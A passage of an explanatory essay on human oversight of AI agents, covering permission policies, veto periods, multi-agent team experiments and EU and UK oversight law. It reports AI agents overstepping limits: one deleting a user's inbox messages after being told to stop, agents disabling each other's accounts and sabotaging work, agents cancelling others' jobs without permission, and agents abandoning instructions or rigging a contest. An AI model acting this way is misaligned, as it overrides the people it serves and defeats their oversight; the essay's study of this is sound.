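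People may also be reluctant to decide in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. Some approved each action, some relied on an AI reviewer, and some set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting things.

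People who set rules let through about 60% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 40% for those who approved each action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they usually said yes. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, people had approved 133. Approving each action therefore worked better than setting rules here, at least over 18 actions. It would be much more tiring with an agent that takes hundreds of actions a day.

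A limit also has to work when the agent ignores or misunderstands it. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical company that lowers its purchasing agent's limit from $20,000 to $10,000 during several days of talks. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. A payment system capped at $10,000 would block the payment, but the company might still have a dispute with the supplier.

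Mandates mainly serve the authority argument, like the document that Baum and colleagues want principals to write. Specific mandates also help with answerability, since anyone can check afterwards whether the agent broke a written limit or the person set a bad one. Mandates do less for the competence argument, because they prevent only the mistakes that somebody foresaw. A $100 budget did not prevent the purchase of the second snowboard, and few people would think to forbid an agent from buying things they already own.

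### A period for veto

A veto period can catch mistakes that nobody foresaw. The agent makes a deal, but the deal takes effect only after a delay, during which the person can cancel it. Zhu and colleagues suggest this to keep the benefits of delegation while giving people back some control. The snowboard buyer would only have had to look at a message and press Cancel.

None of these studies tested a veto period, so it is unclear whether one would preserve the delegate's advantage. Because the AI's deal goes ahead unless somebody cancels it, people would probably cancel fewer good deals than they would alter if the AI only advised them, but they would probably also let more bad deals through. A veto period therefore suits a competent agent that sometimes lacks a fact its user knows.

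This option serves the competence argument and, as long as the person has time to use it, the authority argument. It is weaker on answerability, because a person who doesn't cancel a deal may have agreed to it or may never have looked at it. Suppose an agent closes 200 deals a day and a manager has time to examine 20. If the company treats the other 180 as her decisions because she did not cancel them, it has put her in a moral crumple zone. The company could avoid this by holding only large or unusual deals for her and accepting responsibility for the rest.

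*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests that the marketplace could provide a cooling-off period. This would need to protect both sides, because a buyer who can cancel for a week while the seller remains bound can spend that week looking for a better price. Both sides would therefore need to know about the period and agree on who may cancel, or follow a rule that the marketplace sets for everyone.

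The law could also set the rules. Anthropic writes that legal frameworks for AI models that transact on people's behalf "simply don't exist yet", but there are two templates, neither of which binds anyone until a legislature adopts it. According to the European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, a United Nations commission adopted a model law on automated contracting in 2024. The institute adopted its own model rules for consumers' digital assistants in April 2025. Its *ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants* (2025) explains that these cover the design of the assistants, the contracts they make and their suppliers' liability to third parties.

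### Ratification by both sides

Under *ratification*, a deal takes effect only if the people on both sides accept it. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a version in which people bargained and an AI then tried to improve the deal. Pairs of participants negotiated the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, the language model GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a new agreement, which replaced the old one only if both accepted it.

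The order matters because negotiators have less reason to hide what they want once they have a deal. A buyer who needs the domain for a product launch next week can then safely mention the deadline, and the seller may also want to finish quickly. If the AI's proposal is bad, either of them can reject it and keep the original deal.

Both sides accepted the new agreement in 65 of 75 pairs. Participants who had the AI's help rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it. The AI left the price unchanged in all but two cases and added terms that most pairs had not discussed, such as when the buyer would pay and who would handle the transfer. Earlier software for improving agreements was much less successful. In one study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it, perhaps because they had to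 reopen the negotiation with each other.

Yang and Nyarko take the high acceptance rate as evidence that the AI routinely found agreements that made at least one side better off and neither worse off. That may be true, but acceptance is weak evidence, because Yan's participants also approved many actions that went beyond what they had asked for. The comparison group had no interview after the negotiation, so some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the attention or from hearing that the new deal was good for both sides. Yang and Nyarko also measured satisfaction, not the value of the terms. A stronger test would include some proposals that quietly made one side worse off and count how often that side rejected them.

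Of the three options, ratification best serves the authority argument, because nobody is bound by new terms they have not accepted. It also helps with answerability, since two identifiable people have agreed to the same document. Their signatures mean little, however, if they relied on a misleading summary from their agents. How much ratification helps with competence depends on what people have to judge. The domain buyer could easily tell whether a quick transfer suited her, just as the owner of two snowboards could tell that he needed only one. She would have found it harder to tell whether $2,500, the median price in the experiment, was a good price.

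## Teams of AI agents without a human manager

In Project Deal, each agent represented one person and bargained with agents representing others. Agents can also work as a team on one large job. Somebody then has to divide up the work, track it and decide when it is finished. Managers usually do this in organisations. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of 1,000 agents had completed a very large piece of mathematics in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them.

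### A thousand agents and one theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995. The agents *formalised* the theorem rather than looking for a new proof. Formalising means writing out a proof in enough detail for a computer to check every step, which the agents did in Lean, a programming language for this purpose.

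*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of one lead agent and 999 helpers. The researchers told the lead to split the problem into parts and assign them, and told the helpers to ask the lead if a task was unclear. Each agent had its own virtual computer with no internet access, so the team used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes for each other and log finished work.

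Agents submitted each completed piece of the proof to a shared code repository, where an automatic grader checked it. This check removes much of the need for a manager. Once the grader has accepted a lemma (a smaller result used to prove a larger one), every other agent can build on it without knowing who wrote it or how good the author is. The grader also settles disagreements between agents about whether a proof is correct.

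Before the run, people gave the agents 60 statements to prove, consisting of the theorem and 59 milestones on the way to it. They also supplied a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas with finished proofs. During the run, software reminded the lead agent 19 times how much time remained and encouraged it to keep going. Other software checked each command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions.

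The 47 lemmas came from an earlier formalisation, which Anthropic published in September. Dozens of agents completed it in 11 days, with occasional instructions from a researcher about what to prove next. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements depended on which others. In November, an ordinary database replaced the specialised platform, and an AI lead replaced the researcher.

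The November team was about nine times faster and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. The comparison favours the November team because it had a newer model, many more agents, and access to lemmas that the September team had to prove for itself. Anthropic calls the run a "toy experiment", and Imperatrice (2026) points out in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* that it served to launch a new model.

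AI companies have reported similar successes with other teams. Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, had 16 agents write a 100,000-line compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. It could build the core of the Linux operating system. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), OpenAI announced in September that 10,000 of its agents had solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics in 88 hours, but mathematicians outside the company had not yet reviewed the paper.

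These results are strong evidence against the competence argument for a human manager, at least in this kind of work. They don't affect the authority argument, because people chose the goal. Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. In the Fermat run, people had settled whether the statement matched their intent before the agents started.

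### Two goals that could not both be met

Teams did much worse when they had to balance one goal against another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of Claude agents with a single agent running on the same model. In the main experiment, the agents had to write a program that decides whether to discharge a hospital patient or treat her for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection.

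The agents worked with 400 patient records, and the researchers tested the finished program on 100 others, 28 of them from patients with sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case of sepsis was fatal. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of sepsis cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

No program could achieve both. Catching 95% of the cases meant treating at least 27 patients, at an average cost of at least

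(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 patients, so even a perfect one would catch only half of the cases.

Each team had one manager and eight coders. The manager divided the program into eight parts and gave one to each coder. The coders could see each other's files but could not exchange messages. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model and used the share of sepsis cases caught as the safety score. They also set a second task, a program that recommends news articles, in which the goal of attracting readers conflicted with the goal of avoiding misinformation. The table shows how far the teams' average safety scores fell below the single agent's:

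| Model | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59.5 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35.7 | 16.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.8 | 12.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 4.7 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.9 | 13.8 |

For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the sepsis gap amounts to about 17 more missed patients out of 28, but it had the smallest gap on the news task. A company that has tested one agent, or a team on one task, therefore cannot assume that a team will behave as well on another task.

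The higher safety score is not necessarily the better result, because a program that treated everybody would score 100% but cost $4,000 per patient. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent as their standard because it shows what the model does when given the whole problem. But the hospital, as the principal, had not said how much it would pay to save a life, so the single agent also decided this without authority. This supports the authority argument, although the hospital could have specified the amount in its instructions without supervising any of the work.

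### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, the tendency of each member of a group to do less about a problem because others could act. Psychologists have studied it in witnesses to emergencies since the 1960s. In the sepsis task, every coder had a part to finish, but nobody was responsible for ensuring that the whole program did not send dying patients home.

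The researchers had another Claude model read the agents' transcripts and record whether any agent had tried the complete program on real records, whether any had seen it fail patients, and whether any had then attempted a repair. With Mythos Preview, teams did all three less often than the single agent. Across the experiments, agents in teams were also more likely to ignore a problem they had noticed, explain it away or say that somebody else should fix it.

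If these behaviours explain the gap, it should shrink when one compares runs in which the agents tested, noticed and repaired to the same extent. The researchers made this comparison statistically with 1,054 sepsis runs from all five models. The table shows how many points each arrangement gained over the original team, before and after the adjustment:

| Arrangement | Gain before adjustment | Gain after adjustment |
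|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The single agent's advantage almost disappears, as one would expect if diffusion of responsibility caused most of it. The evidence is not conclusive, because the researchers assigned the arrangements at random but only observed the behaviours. For example, a program that kept crashing might both discourage testing and catch fewer cases. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support every positive finding with a quotation.

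On the news task, the same adjustment explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that could be due to chance. Agents on this task rarely noticed any harm. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis results, but something else probably caused most of the gap on the news task.

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that constraints tend to get lost when a manager splits up a task without repeating them in every part. When building a news program, single agents combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, in 30 of 50 runs, while teams relied on a language model alone in 37 of 50.

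Shen and colleagues also had teams act as consultants on ethically doubtful requests from clients. Agents sometimes raised concerns by email, but colleagues busy with their own parts ignored the concerns and then left those agents off later emails. The final proposals served the client's business goals better but scored lower on ethics, and people who rated 74 of the proposals also judged the teams' work less ethical.

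The problem is not universal, however. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap nearly disappeared on the consulting and sepsis tasks but remained on the news task. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. *Aligning AI Teams* tested only Claude models, so its results may not apply to teams built on other models.

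### Remedies that failed and remedies that worked

An organisation worried about the sepsis program would probably add reviewers. Srinivasan and colleagues tested three ways of doing this: a separate reviewer for each coder, coders reviewing each other, and the manager reviewing everything. None reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. In the earlier study, reviewers mostly ran the existing tests and approved the work.

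Telling coders that each was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not work reliably either, nor did telling them to report concerns to the manager. Something similar happened at Butler Snow, where lawyers relied on each other to check the citations. A group chat raised Mythos Preview's safety score by 54 points but did not help Opus 4.6.

Two remedies did work, especially together. In the first, the manager made one of the eight coders a *safety lead*, responsible for the safety of the finished program and allowed to change any file. In the second, the manager wrote a *safety document* setting out the safety requirements for the whole system before dividing up the work. The lead alone was usually effective, though less so with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.1, while the document alone brought a modest and uneven improvement. With both, the teams matched single agents' sepsis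 scores on every model. On the news task, they came within a few points of the single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, where they remained 8 points behind.

The two remedies seem to work differently. In the second table, most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that a lead helps by testing and repairing the program. The document's benefit hardly changes, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made the coders more cautious in their own parts but didn't make anyone more likely to check the whole program.

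For Mythos Preview, the lead and the document together raised the safety score by 84 points. Since no program can catch more than 100% of cases, the original team must have caught 16% or less on average. A perfect program could have caught 50% within the budget. A real one would catch fewer because it would waste some treatments on healthy patients, but 16% is still very low. The result looks more like a program that nobody had tested properly than a deliberate decision to save money.

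The remedies raised costs, because a safer program treats more patients. A safety lead makes sure that somebody weighs safety against cost, but it favours safety because of its title and does not find a way to achieve both. If the hospital had appointed a budget lead instead, the program might well have missed more patients.

### Agents that serve different people

The sepsis coders had the same instructions about the program's purpose, but the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each serve a different person while drawing on the same limited resource. The study tested up to five models in 77 scenarios across four settings, and compared teams of these agents with a *coordinator*, a single agent that received everybody's requests. Without special instructions, the teams did worse on average than the coordinator in all four settings.

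In one setting, between four and sixteen researchers each asked an agent to complete a list of computing jobs overnight. The agents shared a budget that was too small for all the jobs. In one scenario, four researchers had 92 jobs that needed 288 million tokens (the units in which AI companies measure text), but the budget was 100 million. The agents could message each other and cancel or scale down anyone's jobs. Each agent's user had told it how important that user's jobs were.

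With Claude Opus 5, the coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible value, compared with 30% for the team and 7% for a team whose agents could not communicate. Much of the loss in larger teams was associated with tokens used on jobs that were never finished. Suppose three jobs each need 60 million tokens and the budget is 100 million. If three agents start at once and share the budget equally, every job stops just over halfway and the whole budget is wasted. A coordinator would finish the most valuable job and have 40 million tokens left.

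Many agents in the larger teams also did nothing. As teams of Claude Sonnet 5 agents grew from four to sixteen, the share that ever took any action fell from 66% to 10%. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, although some agents may have held back out of courtesy. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models instead stopped or cut back other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run. Those runs usually produced more total value, but the people whose jobs were stopped would probably have been unhappy.

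Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent that had no jobs of its own and directed the others. Every version of the lead helped at every team size, including one that could only give advice. When the researchers told the lead to put the most valuable jobs first, teams serving four or eight people did better than the coordinator, but teams serving sixteen did not.

In another setting, AI personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for up to sixteen people. One person made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish or eating early because of medication. The coordinator honored the request about twice as often as the team did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the final order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent ordered before reading it.

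Appointing a lead agent made almost no difference in these cases. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 47% succeeded if only the lead could place the order, compared with 46% if nothing was changed. When software blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, 73% succeeded. The lead had sole control over the order but could place it without the information it needed, which Sterz and colleagues call causal power without epistemic access.

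The other two settings also needed different remedies. In one, agents competed to get software changes into a release before a deadline. They did well with or without a lead once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. In the other, agents for patients sought urgent appointments at a full clinic. Stricter instructions, such as not giving an urgent patient an alternative to a same-day visit, raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

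These comparisons leave out some reasons for having separate agents. People may not want to share their plans with a coordinator, or may doubt that it will put their interests first. The scores also depend on the researchers' judgement of what each job was worth. Opus 5 agents divided the computing budget more evenly than several other models, and some laboratories might prefer that to the highest total value. Somebody has to decide whether total value or equal treatment matters more before a lead can rank jobs by value.

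### Teams that think alike and teams at war

Adding more agents does not necessarily widen the range of ideas. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that in an early trial of a game-building exercise, 18 of 30 agents gave their separate copies of the code the same name. In another experiment, agents shared a system that could process only a limited number of jobs. They all tried to get ahead by constantly sending requests, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

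Groups also made poor use of what their members knew. In one test, four agents had to make a decision together, such as whom to hire. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held a private fact that favoured the right one. Groups running on Claude Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Human committees have the same weakness, so this is a reason to be careful about groups rather than to prefer people over AI agents.

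Agents benefited more clearly from working together in a search for security flaws in software. A team of 45 agents that could share a forum and review each other's findings found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. However, the team used about four times as much computing and could search more widely. In the parts of the code that both groups searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computing. Only 12 flaws were found by both groups, so a company would find more by using both methods.

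Teams of AI agents given 12 hours to build a fantasy game all produced bad ones, with confusing controls and a pace no human player could follow. Appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference. Anthropic concludes that the models have poor taste in games and still need a lot of human direction. This somewhat supports the competence argument, though the researchers did not test a team with a human director for comparison.

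One experiment gave three agents incompatible orders. Each had to convert the same program into a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the others' work, and disguised their own code as someone else's.

Newer models reached truces more often. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas in most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the conflict ended by force or did not end. In many of the truces, the agents apologised, removed their harmful code and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead held a contest to see which programming language ran fastest, and the losers gave up.

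A contest is better than sabotage, but it does not settle who was entitled to choose the programming language. The losing agents abandoned their instructions without asking the people who had given them. The agent that favoured Rust also looked for contest rules that would seem neutral but help it win. Asking the three people to agree on a language would have respected their authority and probably taken them less time than the agents spent fighting.

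### An AI chief executive

Project Vend, a small shop that AI agents ran in Anthropic's offices, shows that an AI manager may add little if it has the same weaknesses as its staff. In the first phase, an agent named Claudius lost money because it gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) explains that the company appointed a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive for the second phase. Cash set sales targets, and financial decisions needed its approval.

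The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but when Claudius asked to treat a customer leniently, Cash, the chief executive, agreed about eight times as often as it refused. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and these cost the shop more than discounts because it gave up the full price. The two agents also sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". The shop started to make a profit, but possibly despite Cash's management.

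Claudius and Cash ran on the same model, so they tended to miss the same things. When an employee proposed a contract to lock in a price for onions in January, both agents were enthusiastic. Another employee had to tell them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Requiring approval does little good if the approver would have made the same mistake. For example, an AI code reviewer can overlook the same faults as the AI that wrote the code.

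Anthropic found that procedures helped the shop much more than the AI chief executive did. Claudius, the agent that ran the shop, had to look up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, so its quotes became higher and more realistic. A third agent, which designed and sold branded clothing, also did well, probably because its job was clearly separate from the others'. People still had to stock the shelves and step in when the agents got into awkward situations with customers. The models are now more than a year old, so a current one might run the shop better.

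### Shared goals and conflicting interests

The results are less contradictory than they look, because the teams faced different kinds of task:

| Task | Did goals conflict? | Did every result face a check? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formalising Fermat's Last Theorem | No | Yes, by a program | Complete proof |
| Finding security flaws | No | Yes, by another agent | 266 flaws |
| Building a fantasy game | No | No | Bad games |
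| Sepsis program | Yes, within the instructions | No | Far more missed cases than a single agent with three of five models |
| Shared computing budget | Yes, between users | No | Less than half the coordinator's value with both Claude models |
| Converting one program into three languages | Yes, between instructions | No | Sabotage, often followed by a truce |

Agents did best without a human manager when they shared a goal and had a reliable check on whether they had met it. An automatic check does part of a manager's work, because it keeps bad work out of the final product and shows everyone what remains to be done. Results are much more useful when checking them is required rather than optional. In the sepsis task, any coder could have run the program on the training records and counted the missed patients, but the arrangement did not require anyone to do so.

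A check also cannot settle a conflict between goals. By counting missed patients, the hospital could have learned how many people its budget put at risk, but it would still have had to decide what number was acceptable.

This distinction fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly. The tasks differed in many other ways, and the Fermat team used a newer model than the other teams. Researchers could test it with one model and one task, for example by giving the sepsis team a budget large enough to meet both goals and adding a grader that rejects unsafe programs. If the team still did badly, the distinction would be missing something important.

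*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) gives a reason not to rely on better models alone when agents compete for scarce resources. The truces that Mythos 5 reached are more encouraging, but they depended on the agents discovering the conflict and choosing to settle it.

### Whether the lead has to be human

The most successful remedy in the sepsis task was to put an agent in charge of safety. It ran on the same model as the other coders, which had neglected safety when nobody had the job, but now one agent was responsible for the whole program and had permission to repair it. In the computing task, the team lead was also an agent. These experiments are good evidence that somebody must hold such a role, but they don't show that it must be a human.

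Seymour Cash and the lead that placed group orders both showed that a title alone is not enough. Whoever holds it also needs the relevant information, and judgement that differs from the team's where the team tends to make mistakes. A person might have both, as might an agent running on a different model or a simple program that blocks orders while messages remain unread.

To show that a human is better in the role, researchers would have to vary who holds it and keep everything else the same. Some sepsis teams would have a doctor as safety lead, some an agent running on the team's own model and some an agent running on a different model, all with the same information, powers and time. If the teams with doctors caught more sepsis cases at the same cost, that would support the competence argument. Doing better than teams with no lead would not be enough, because teams with an AI lead do that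 too.

Such a trial would need to be fairly large because the sepsis scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of about 27 points. With 30 runs in each group, researchers could reliably detect a difference between human and AI leads only if it was about 20 points or more. To detect a difference of 10 points, they would need about 115 runs in each group, and a doctor to lead every run in the human-led group.

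Testing the authority argument requires a different measure. Before the agents started, the hospital's managers would privately record how much they would spend to catch one more case. Some leads, human and AI, would be able to ask the managers questions, and others would not. If the AI leads that could ask questions matched the managers' wishes as closely as the human leads that could, the important thing would be access to the people entitled to decide. If managers or patients still rejected an AI lead's decisions when those decisions matched their stated wishes, that would be evidence that they wanted a person in the role for its own sake.

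A human lead would also have to be able to do the job, which seems feasible with nine agents. In the Fermat run, however, a lead who stayed awake for all 28.7 hours and divided her time equally would have had 1.7 minutes for each agent. She would have depended on summaries written by the agents she was supposed to supervise, so she could probably have contributed more by checking the 60 statements before the agents began.

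## The European Union's requirement for human oversight

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, will soon require human oversight of high-risk uses of AI. These include many in employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The rules will therefore cover software that ranks job applicants, and probably the housing office's system too.

Suppose a logistics company receives 500 applications for a planning job and has time for 20 interviews. An AI system ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the 30 highest-ranked applications, invites 18 people from the top 20 and two from the next ten, and rejects everyone else with a few clicks. One rejected applicant is well qualified but ranked 143rd because the system did not recognise the words she used to describe her experience. European and British law contain three rules for judging whether the recruiter's involvement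 was enough.

### What the provider must build in

Article 14 of the AI Act applies to the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, starts with the provider's general duty to design the system, including its interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use.

The second paragraph requires oversight to aim at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in proper use and in misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A provider can easily foresee that a busy recruiter will not read low-ranked applications, so it probably could not excuse a bad result just by saying that she should have read them.

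Under the third paragraph, the safeguards must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, specify them for the customer to put in place, or do both. For example, the ranking software could hide an applicant's rank until the recruiter has recorded her own opinion, or the provider could instruct the company to have someone read a sample of low-ranked applications.

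The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts safely

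The requirement covers causal power and epistemic access, two of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. It does less for self-control, since a tired recruiter may know about automation bias and still give in to it. It does nothing for fitting intentions, which a provider can hardly build into software. The heart-sound AI, whose breakdown most doctors missed, would satisfy the clause on overriding but arguably fail the one on monitoring for faults.

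The fifth paragraph adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition that picks people out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

The word "separately" is important because, as with AI code reviewers, a second check adds little if it repeats the first one's mistakes. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police judged matches to be correct at three times the true rate, which is a good reason to want a second check. But the two-person rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law, so a false match that could lead to an arrest may not get a second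 check.

### The employer's duties and when they start

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. An employer must tell its workers before using such a system on them, and the logistics company would have to tell applicants that it was using one to help decide about them.

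The article sets no minimum time per case, maximum workload or standard for how many errors an overseer should catch. McClune (2026) complains in the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you* that nobody says who the overseer is or how to enforce the requirement. This slightly overstates the problem, because the terms "authority" and "support" do set some limits. A recruiter whose manager forbids her to depart from the ranking lacks authority, and one who has ten seconds for each application arguably lacks support.

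Organisations have broken both of these conditions. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a Polish system that sorted unemployed people into three categories between 2014 and 2019. According to its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), advisers could formally change a person's category, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. An employment office whose managers did the same now would have trouble showing that its advisers had the authority Article 26 requires.

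These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but Cooley reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives a start date of 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions a grace period for systems already on the market.

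The amending law also softened a general duty to teach staff about AI. Organisations must still support their employees' learning, but AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) explains that they need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. Article 26 still requires overseers to be competent. The logistics company will therefore need to know that its recruiter can oversee the AI competently, though it has no such obligation for a colleague who uses AI to draft emails.

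### When a score is already the decision

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already protects the rejected applicant. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can at least demand human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

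In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) made it harder for companies to avoid this rule by adding a token human approval at the end. The case is usually called the SCHUFA judgment, after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her access to her data and to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

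The CJEU disagreed with that last point and held that a "decision" can include the calculation of a score. SCHUFA produced its scores automatically, and according to the German court, banks almost always refused consumers whose scores were too low. A score therefore counts as a decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. On this reasoning, such a score is still an automated decision even if a bank employee signs the refusal afterwards.

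The court was worried about a gap in the law. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain its calculation, and the bank could not have explained it because it generally did not know how the score worked. Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the judgment closes this gap by placing Article 22's obligations on the agency as well as the lender.

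The court did not say how strongly an organisation must rely on a score, and "almost all cases" is a poor guide to recruitment. A bank could lend to every applicant with good credit, but a company with 500 applicants for 20 interviews has to reject 96% of the applicants. If the recruiter had chosen at random, she would still have rejected about 96% of the 480 people ranked below 20th. She rejected 478 of them, or 99.6%, which does not look much higher.

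The invitations are stronger evidence that the ranking influenced her. She invited 90% of the top 20 applicants and 0.4% of the others. If the ranking had not influenced her, she would have invited about 4% of each group. But a recruiter who had read all 500 applications might have chosen nearly the same people, so the invitations are not conclusive, and a court would also need to know what she read.

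### The British test and the rejected applicant

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it. The UK's data protection regulator had taken a similar view in 2020, in guidance quoted by Green, which said that a decision does not escape Article 22 "just because a human has 'rubberstamped' it". European regulators had already warned against involvement that was only a "token gesture".

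The British test depends on what the person did, while the SCHUFA judgment depends on how much the score influenced the result. They usually lead to the same answer, but they could differ if a recruiter spent ten minutes on every application and then followed the ranking each time because she trusted it more than her own judgement. Her involvement might well be meaningful under the British test, although the company would still be drawing strongly on the ranking.

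The British test is the simplest to apply to the applicant ranked 143rd. The recruiter never opened her application, so the recruiter's involvement could hardly have been meaningful.

Under the SCHUFA judgment, she would have a good argument that the ranking was itself the decision, especially if an outside firm had produced it. The ranking would then be unlawful unless an exception applied, and she could demand meaningful information about how it worked. The case was about credit scores, though, so applying it to rankings is an inference. If the company ran the software itself, the court's concern about a gap in the law would apply less strongly, but the company could still hardly claim that a person had considered her application.

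Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act may protect the applicant less. The company would have to tell her about the system, train the recruiter and give them the authority to override it. The company could do all this without anyone reading her application, unless the provider's instructions required someone to read it or a regulator decided that the recruiter lacked the necessary support.

The result would be clearer for an applicant ranked 12th if the recruiter read his application and rejected him because he could not start until the autumn. She would have gone against the ranking for her own reason, so a person would have made the decision under any of these rules.

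A company can also comply with all three and still reject the wrong person. If the recruiter had attentively read the application from the woman ranked 143rd but failed to see that she was qualified, the recruiter's involvement would have been meaningful without preventing the mistake.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, argues that this problem is normal. He examined 41 laws, proposals, guidelines and other policy documents about human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all of them assume an ability to oversee algorithms that people mostly lack.

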